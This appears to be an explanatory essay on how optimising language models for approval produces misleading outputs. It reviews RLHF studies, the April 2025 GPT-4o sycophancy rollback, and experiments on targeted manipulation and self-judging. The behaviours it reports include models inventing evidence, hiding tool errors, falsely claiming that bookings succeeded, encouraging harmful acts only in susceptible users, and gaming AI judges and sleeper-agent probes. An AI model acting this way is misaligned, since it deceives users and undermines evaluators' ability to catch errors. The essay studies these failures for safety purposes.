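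Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the further training, so the later errors didn't come from harder questions. The reading task had only two options, so the model must have picked the same wrong answer both times. The whole rise of 24 points in that task therefore came from changes in the model's arguments. In the terms of the earlier example, training turned plain errors into hidden ones.

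The other figures reveal where the extra approval went. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that people approve, $E$ the share they misjudge, $C$ the share that are correct, and $W$ the share that are wrong and accepted. Approved outputs are either wrong and accepted or right and accepted. Misjudged outputs are either wrong and accepted or right and rejected. Adding the two counts $W$ twice and every correct output once, so

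$$W=\frac{A+E-C}{2}.$$

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape language models, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the general reward. Given that figure, $W$ rose by about 9 points, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. In programming, if correctness stayed the same, $W$ rose by about 14 points, which also accounts for the entire rise. Under the task-specific reward, $W$ rose by about 11 points while approval rose by only 6, so people must also have accepted fewer right answers.

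Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because readers used their full three minutes on both models' outputs, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.049 from only ten people.

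The analysis counted "unsure" answers as rejections, so some of the errors "caught" at the start may have been muddled arguments that left a reader undecided. But evaluators also made more confident mistakes on the later outputs. More readers said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer, while programmers mostly moved to 75%.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on ground truth, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had when the reward was a proxy for approval. So the effect depends heavily on the choice of reward, not just on reinforcement learning.

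### What got past people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training on approval. The invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer before training, but afterwards it included plausible statistics, and one evaluator cited such figures as the reason for agreeing. The model also got better at picking real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. These could mislead even a reader who looked them up.

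The model's arguments also became more consistent. The earlier model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, so anyone who read to the end could see the error. The later model's arguments supported one answer throughout, and where they confused cause and effect, the confusion was less obvious.

In programming, the later model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even when they were further from correct than the earlier model's wrong programs, which typically failed the first test. In one pair, only the later model's program passed the evaluator's tests, although it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

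The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic wrote tests instead, which training had prepared the programs to pass. And the programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Even if people miss these errors, the model's internal activity might reveal them. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. Its designers built it to catch *sleeper agents*, models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. The probe is based on the difference between a model's activity on a text in which an assistant says it is helpful and its activity on one in which the assistant denies it. Given one flawed and one sound program from a sleeper agent, the probe ranks them correctly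 99.3% of the time.

The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval, even after the researchers replaced the simple comparison with a small trained network and kept the best of many settings. One plausible reason is that a sleeper agent has to detect the trigger before it writes bad code, which produces an internal signal that a probe can find. A model whose wrong programs merely happen to pass easy tests may have no internal state that distinguishes them from its correct ones. Evidently, a method that catches deliberately planted deception won't necessarily catch errors selected by approval, though the test covered only one kind of probe and other methods might do better.

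### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues presented their training methods as standard practice, in contrast to earlier studies in which researchers had built misleading models on purpose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They argue that the experiment made misleading arguments almost the only way to score well, though they don't question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They had planned to build on the study, but became suspicious when their own runs of its code produced models that gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

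They found two problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models scored each answer and argument without the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of the average passage, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave both the full and the shortened stories to another model, GPT-4o. It judged the shortened story insufficient to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o's judgments can be wrong, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

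A model in this position can't learn to be right very often, but it can learn to argue better for whichever answer it picks. Even before any training on approval, the starting model that Wen and colleagues released answered B 88.5% of the time, and they hadn't known this. Counting its answers would have revealed the pattern, but someone judging one argument at a time has no reason to suspect it.

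Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original training with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. Then they made three changes. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model in training reasoned before answering and the reward model's prompt identified which quotations appeared in the story.

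With the story available to both sides, answering correctly became a good way to score well, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. The researchers no longer saw *reward hacking*, which they defined as the reward going up while accuracy goes down.

Chandna and colleagues then shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy barely rose above chance, which confirms that the missing text had prevented the model from learning. But reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline in accuracy, and the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. They did not test these two changes separately; each run took eight high-end processors about three days, on an academic budget.

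Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly than what Wen and colleagues measured. Their definition excludes runs where the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, even though the model may still be learning to argue more persuasively for wrong answers. The original study's main finding was of this kind, since correctness hardly changed while people's false positive rate jumped. Checking whether the same thing happened in the new runs would require human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue, plausibly, that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, but a model may have done so even if its accuracy stays flat.

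They also re-ran only one of the three experiments. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same flaw, because that reward model never saw the stories either. For programming, they inspected the data without retraining. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

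Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to simulate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They added that earlier studies of how weak evaluators might supervise stronger systems had also used judges who couldn't read the whole passage. They defended shortening the stories by saying that common training libraries also cut off long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They still called the effect unintended because they had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

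This defence of the reward model is reasonable up to a point, since real evaluators do approve things they haven't checked. But a hurried reader sees some of the passage, while this reward model was given none of it. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier work, a judge without the passage had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater. They also note that the original paper doesn't mention these choices.

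The reply is less convincing about the shortened stories. Simulating a hurried evaluator is no reason to hide the full text from the model being evaluated. An assistant that summarises a report has usually read it, even if its user hasn't. Cost may explain why the researchers cut the stories, but the result applies mainly to systems that also lack the full text.

### Why a partial view rewards appearances

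Lang and colleagues analyse the case the reply refers to, in which only the evaluator lacks information. In their theory, the system sees everything, and a person rates it from a partial view.

Let $s$ be what actually happened, $G(s)$ its real value to the person, and $O(s)$ the part of it that the person sees. From that part the person forms a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$, the probability that some sequence of events $s'$ took place. The value they assign is the average over everything they think might have happened:

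$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\bigl(s'\mid O(s)\bigr)\,G(s').$$

When the person compares two runs, they tend to prefer the one with the higher $G_{\text{obs}}$, and they do so more reliably when the difference is bigger. With enough comparisons, a reward model can recover the exact differences in $G_{\text{obs}}$ from these preferences. However, two runs that look the same always have the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, even if one succeeded and the other failed. Training on the ratings therefore maximises average $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of average $G$.

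Their software example, in which an assistant can hide error messages, shows how this can favour the worse action. The assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now stop or try to install a second program that depends on it. Success is worth 11 in total, a visible failure −4, and stopping after the driver 1. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user would rather know about it. Suppose that the installation works half the time, and that a user who sees no message about the second program thinks a hidden failure is as likely as no attempt. The user then values seeing no message at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

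| What the assistant does next | Real value, on average | Value in the user's estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding a failure lowers the real value of the outcome from −4 to −5 but raises the user's estimate of it from −4 to −2. Training on the user's ratings therefore favours hiding failures, although showing them is better. With these numbers, this holds until the user is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure.

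Making the user more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose that the installation works only one time in ten and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best choice is now to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the user sees only silence and values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the user rates it correctly. Training therefore favours the open attempt, even though it is worse, because it doesn't look like a hidden failure. This is the fault in which a system sacrifices real value to make a better impression.

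A user who knew exactly how the assistant behaves, and reasoned perfectly from that, would get the value right on average. Real evaluators don't have this exact knowledge, especially while training is still changing the assistant's behaviour.

Lang and colleagues also tried building the person's beliefs into the training, so that the algorithm accounts for what the person can't see. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, the adapted version found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the algorithm can't learn from the ratings how the user values each of those two outcomes. The method also requires knowing the person's beliefs, which is hardly realistic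 for anything complicated.

The reading experiment fits half of this theory. Its reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, so a right answer and a wrong one with equally convincing arguments could get the same score. The other half doesn't fit, because the software assistant can detect whether the installation failed, while the reading model mostly couldn't identify the right answer.

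### What the two studies support

The reading results make more sense when sorted by who had access to the story. The control that rewarded right answers belongs in this comparison, because its reward came from people who had read the whole passage. (It probably used the same shortened stories as the other runs.)

| | Reward informed by the full story | Reward without the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the full story** | Chandna and colleagues: accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and nobody measured what people accepted | Neither study tested this |
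| **Model has only the beginning** | Wen and colleagues' control: accuracy rose, and false positives rose far less | Wen and colleagues: accuracy flat, false positives up about 24 points. Chandna and colleagues' shortened version: accuracy near chance, with no human evaluators |

The large effect on people appeared when both the reward and the model lacked what was needed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When both had it, accuracy improved substantially. The reading experiments therefore support the claim that if a reward can't reflect whether an answer is correct and the model can't work it out, training will improve only how convincing the answer sounds. They don't establish the broader claim that ordinary training on approval makes a model more misleading without making it more accurate.

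Higher accuracy also doesn't settle how well people can detect the errors that remain. The corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and those errors might be harder to spot than the earlier ones. If people's false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, the wrong answers they accepted would have fallen from about 24% of all outputs to 20%. Users would be slightly better off overall, but they would catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors.

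The table has no entry for an informed model with an uninformed reward. Lang and colleagues' theory describes this combination, and the robot hand in front of the camera also matches it. This combination is arguably the most important one for capable systems, which often have more information than the people who rate them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of misleading language in AI assistants, gives some indirect evidence that approval and misleading language can increase together. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common on one of its benchmarks. But counting such language doesn't measure how many wrong answers evaluators accepted.

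Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is probably the best evidence in either study that approval selects errors which a similar evaluator will miss. The model saw the complete problem about two-thirds of the time, and its reward depended on whether the program worked, but only as measured by two easy tests. After this training, people who wrote easy tests of their own missed 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30% before it. The full set of tests exposed every one of these errors. But the experiment used ten students and one small model, and nobody has yet repeated it with complete problem descriptions and room for longer programs.

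## Ratings from users: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged answers to someone else's questions, whereas a chatbot's users rate replies to their own, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users often have a view about what the answer should be, and a model that can infer this view from the message can win approval by agreeing with it. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong.

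In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Several kinds of evaluator had examined the update before its release and disagreed about it.

### What researchers already knew

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

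To find out whether human ratings encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. In each pair, a person had picked the better reply. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those labels to predict the picks. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage. The raters' bias towards agreement was therefore mild.

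Sharma and colleagues also checked whether people who don't hold a false belief can tell when a reply panders to it. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd-workers, who had no internet access, two replies to each: one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time on the hardest ones. Someone who doesn't hold a false belief is a better evaluator of these replies than someone who does, but may still not know the facts.

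The reward model selected fewer sycophantic replies when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it scored, so an inability to recognize sycophancy doesn't fully explain its errors. Stronger selection didn't always increase sycophancy. Best-of-n with the ordinary reward model reduced two of the three kinds they measured, while some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

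### What OpenAI added to the reward

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

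Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition that shows how this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of a base model's replies that agree with a user's false belief, and let $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ be the average rewards for agreeing and for correcting the user. If the training is weak and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, the share of agreeing replies changes by about

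$$\Delta p\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right).$$

Training makes agreement more common if it scores higher on average than correction, and less common if it scores lower. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agreement starts 1 point behind and that two changes to the training each raise its relative score by 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves agreement 0.4 points behind, so training still reduces it. Both changes together put it 0.2 points ahead, so training increases it. OpenAI usually tests many adjustments separately and then combines them, so only tests of the combined model can reveal such a reversal.

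With stronger training, average rewards are no longer enough to predict whether agreement will become more common. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections receive higher rewards on average.

This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

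### Who noticed

*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The resulting article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds to the company's account of the tests, which included an A/B test that gave the update to a small number of users.

| Evaluator | What it measured | Verdict on the update |
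|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Users in the trial | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | They preferred it and came back more often |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in long hands-on sessions | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Users after release | Anything they cared to complain about | The most vocal ones objected immediately |

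The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward signal came from. Even if the people in the trial had supplied no ratings for training, they judged replies to their own messages in the same way as the people who had. If training had taught the model to win a thumbs-up by flattering people, this would have appeared in the trial as an improvement. Errors can transfer in this way between evaluators who are different people but share a blind spot.

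The offline tests failed because none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, not because flattery skewed their results. That gap was avoidable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues released theirs in 2023.

The expert testers were people too, but they did notice something. They knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy, and judged the model against them. They probably also cared less than ordinary users about whether the model praised their ideas.

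Two things may explain why the public reacted so differently from the users in the trial. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The user already knew the idea was bad, so the praise exposed the fault instead of earning a thumbs-up. People who complain in public are also a self-selected minority, while a trial averages over all its users. The average rating may have stayed high even as the complaints spread, though OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

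### Detecting the problem and acting on it

OpenAI therefore had a warning before the release, but it chose to trust good test results over the testers' subjective impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Better detection alone would not have prevented that decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

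How serious the mistake was depends on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Ignoring the testers would be more understandable if they often say that harmless updates feel off.

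OpenAI began rolling the update out on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. The trial probably compared the April update with the March one. If so, it could have measured only how much more the April update flattered people, not how much both versions did.

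OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy, which address the gap in detection. It would also allow problems such as deception or a bad personality to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. This addresses the failure to act. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might help because people can discover later that they got bad advice. It also considered an extra testing phase for volunteers, which may add little if they only rate their own conversations but could add more if they explain what bothers them.

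### A model that misbehaves only with some users

The GPT-4o update flattered so many users that they soon noticed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied a less noticeable case, in which only a few users reward bad behaviour.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

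In one of four settings, simulated users talked to the model as if it were a therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Some wanted encouragement to do what they were tempted to do. When every user rewarded such encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behaviour, although its developer had trained it to be safe.

The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. Short profiles described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. This was the best way to earn high ratings because the two groups rewarded different responses.

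The model also learned to treat susceptible users differently when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In other runs, half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to misbehave with users who liked red but not with those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. When both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, the model used the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

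These were simulations, and some details were unrealistic. The study shows that training on ratings can produce such targeting, but not how often this happens in real products. Harmful behaviour also appeared after the same kind of training in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the basic effect isn't limited to one small model.

### Adding an AI judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by using GPT-4o-mini as a judge that vetoed conversations it classified as harmful. They tested three ways of prompting the judge. In most runs they removed the vetoed conversations from the training data, and in another variant they used them as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked well in every setting.

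In the clearest failure, the model tried to book flights, hotels or events with a tool that always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. Without a judge, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Adding the judge stopped this lie, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on their travel plans. The judge could see the error and had been told that hiding one from the user was deceptive, yet it missed much of this subtler behaviour. Selection by both users and the judge favoured misbehaviour that both accepted.

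In the therapy setting, by contrast, the judge correctly removed the plainly harmful conversations, leaving borderline ones that were much less harmful. Training on these still made the model produce plainly harmful replies again. The judge could recognise such replies, so it might have worked better checking the model's finished replies than filtering its training data.

One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4o-mini also measured most of the harmful behaviour after training. The researchers asked it different questions then, including whether the model had discouraged the user from booking. But it may have missed some of the same errors it had failed to veto, so the vetoes may have helped less than they appeared to.

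### Why averaging over evaluators can miss the error

Combining evaluators helps only if some of them see outputs that contain the error. In the earlier example of a hundred outputs, every evaluator inspected the same outputs. But people who test a chatbot by talking to it each see different outputs, and they may never encounter an error that depends on who the user is.

Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations, 20 of them with susceptible users, and gives harmful replies only in those 20. The susceptible users approve, so the average rating goes up. A panel of outside testers who talk to the model as themselves will find nothing if none of them has the trait that triggers the behaviour. More generally, if a share $q$ of the test conversations contain the trigger and the model errs in a share $h$ of those, the average error rate in the test is $qh$. Adding testers makes the estimate of this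 rate more precise, but if $q$ is zero, the test will find no errors however many testers there are.

A better check is to have an outsider read the susceptible users' conversations, because in the therapy setting almost anyone else would see that the advice was harmful. But an outsider who reads 50 of the 1,000 conversations at random will find one harmful reply on average, and has a 36% chance of finding none. Knowing which users are susceptible would make the search much easier, but an outsider would not think to sort users by favourite colour, the trait that identifies the susceptible ones.

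Williams and colleagues observed this problem when they ran their trained models on standard tests, including Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed even for models trained with only susceptible users, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They recommend examining suspicious replies from the training conversations, because those conversations contain whatever cues the model has learned.

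Paid evaluators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about them. It can only learn errors that evaluators in general tend to miss, unless the evaluators chat with it themselves and reveal something about their views. A chatbot with memory has far more information about its users. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

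A small trial of the GPT-4o update would have had trouble measuring harm to vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a later OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a trial of 10,000. There is no evidence that the update targeted vulnerable people.

### Sycophancy since the update

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's report on the new model. On a fixed set of messages, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

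This is a large reduction on a test that OpenAI did not have in April, but OpenAI measured it itself. According to the review, making sycophancy subtler could also make it more dangerous, because people may stop noticing it. That is a real risk if a developer trains a model to score lower on sycophancy.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* added more test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Language models grade the replies, so the tests may miss errors that those models are bad at detecting.

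The scores also don't show how many sycophantic replies users would recognise. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and finds that the research doesn't examine how people perceive the replies.

It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from selection. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. A claim in the question already swayed every base model, and did so more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This looks like an error copied from the training text, since a base model has only learned to predict text.

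The base models largely didn't drop an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the user suggested an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. This looks more like a selected error, but developers had trained some of the affected versions only to imitate example answers. Training on preferences can't have caused the behavior in those versions, unless someone had already chosen the examples according to their preferences.

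## A model trained against its own verdicts on school mathematics

It is hard to say how many of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, or how many of those its users accepted, because conversation has no answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a preprint by Chenyu Zhou, uses school mathematics problems, which each have one right answer. Zhou trained small language models to satisfy an AI judge on these problems and compared every answer with the correct number. The judge was the model itself, so the system and its evaluator started with the same knowledge and the same gaps.

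The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families and larger judges from the same family also accepted more of the wrong answers than before.

### The training loop

The models came from Qwen3, a family of open language models, and the main one had 4 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers.

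In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. Each answer consisted of a final number and a short account of the working. The same model then graded each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as accepting it. Its instructions were to grade strictly and to solve the problem independently.

Zhou paired two answers to a question whenever the judge had accepted one and rejected the other. He then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. A question produced no pairs if the judge gave all four answers the same verdict.

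Zhou audited the models on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, which were not used in training. A program compared each final number with the answer key, which neither the model nor the judge ever had access to.

Since the model was also the judge, acceptance could have risen because training had made the judge more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original judge grade answers from before and after training on a subset of 128 test questions. The share of wrong answers it accepted (its false positive rate) rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers themselves had become more acceptable to the judge.

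The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers it had accepted before training, so the model didn't get them accepted by padding them.

In a control experiment, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but trained the model to prefer answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the matching runs that used the judge's verdicts, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. As in Wen and colleagues' control, the harm came from what the training rewarded.

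Even the control, which was trained on the answer key, gained only 3 points, so flat accuracy after training on the judge's verdicts isn't much of a failure. The rise in accepted errors is more informative.

### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the false positive rate, and $m$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share $1-m$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is

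$$A=a(1-m)+(1-a)f.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$A-a=(1-a)f-am\le 1-a.$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. This is plain arithmetic and holds for any evaluator, human or machine.

Zhou's figures fit the formula. Before training, accuracy was 20.9%, and in the run the paper reports in full, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones. The formula then gives a gap of 51 points and an acceptance rate of 72%, both of which match the paper. After training, the judge in that run accepted 90.6% of wrong answers, which gives a gap of about 72 points. The average gap over three runs was 73.5 points, out of a possible 80 or so.

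Zhou also trained models of four sizes and audited them on the smaller and slightly easier set of 128 questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy after training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 84.1 points | 63.5 points |
| 4 billion | 29.9% | 70.1 points | 60.9 points |
| 8 billion | 33.1% | 66.9 points | 62.0 points |
| 14 billion | 39.1% | 60.9 points | 53.1 points |

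Every model reached at least three quarters of its limit. The largest model had the smallest gap, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes. Its judge still accepted nearly all of them.

A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can detect errors. If a model is right 95% of the time and its judge accepts every answer, the gap is only 5 points, but the false positive rate is 100%. The gap can be zero while the judge accepts many wrong answers, if it rejects just as many right ones. The false positive rate matters more to someone who relies on the judge to find the remaining errors.

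### Judges that took no part in the training

Zhou next gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to four other judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and two larger Qwen3 models. None of them had influenced the training, so any rise in the errors they accepted is transfer. The panel in the last row consists of the original Qwen judge, Llama and Gemma, and accepts an answer only if all three do. The figures come from a single run on the full test set. The last column is calculated from the rates Zhou reports.

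| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Unanimous panel | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more errors after training. The rate rose by 25 points for the model's own judge and by almost as much for Qwen3-8B, but by only 9 points for Llama.

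Llama still rejected the largest share of the wrong answers, 43%, but it also rejected 35% of the right ones, so its rejections are weak evidence of an error. Out of 100 answers, about 80 of them wrong, it would reject 35 wrong answers and 7 right ones. That means 83% of the answers it rejected would be wrong, hardly more than the 80% that were wrong overall. Qwen3-14B would miss most of the errors, rejecting only 19 wrong answers, but it would reject just one right answer, so about 95% of the answers it rejected would be wrong.

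The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, because Qwen and Gemma accepted nearly every wrong answer that Llama accepted. This was already true before training, when all three judges accepted 44% of wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected if they had erred independently. After training, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. Much of the overlap therefore existed from the start, and training led the model to make more of the errors that all three judges miss.

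Zhou counts 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted after training. For 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the answer before training, which presumably refers to the model's earlier answer to the same question.

### Training against another judge or a panel

Using a different model as the grader reduced the gap between acceptance and accuracy but still left it large. When Zhou trained a Qwen model on Llama's verdicts, acceptance ended up about 40 points above accuracy, compared with 61 points for self-grading at the same model size.

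Zhou then used the unanimous panel as the reward, and the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which was held out of this training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers afterwards, up from 56%.

When the model was trained on its own verdicts, the same 14-billion-parameter judge had gone from 57% to 77%. A panel may thus select errors that transfer more widely than those a single judge selects, since an error must get past three judges to earn a reward. However, the two sets of runs may not be exactly comparable, and Zhou tried only one panel of this kind.

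Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, but this helped little, and the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer first nearly eliminated the false positives, but Gozel (2026) cautions in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that this works only if the judge's own answer is right.

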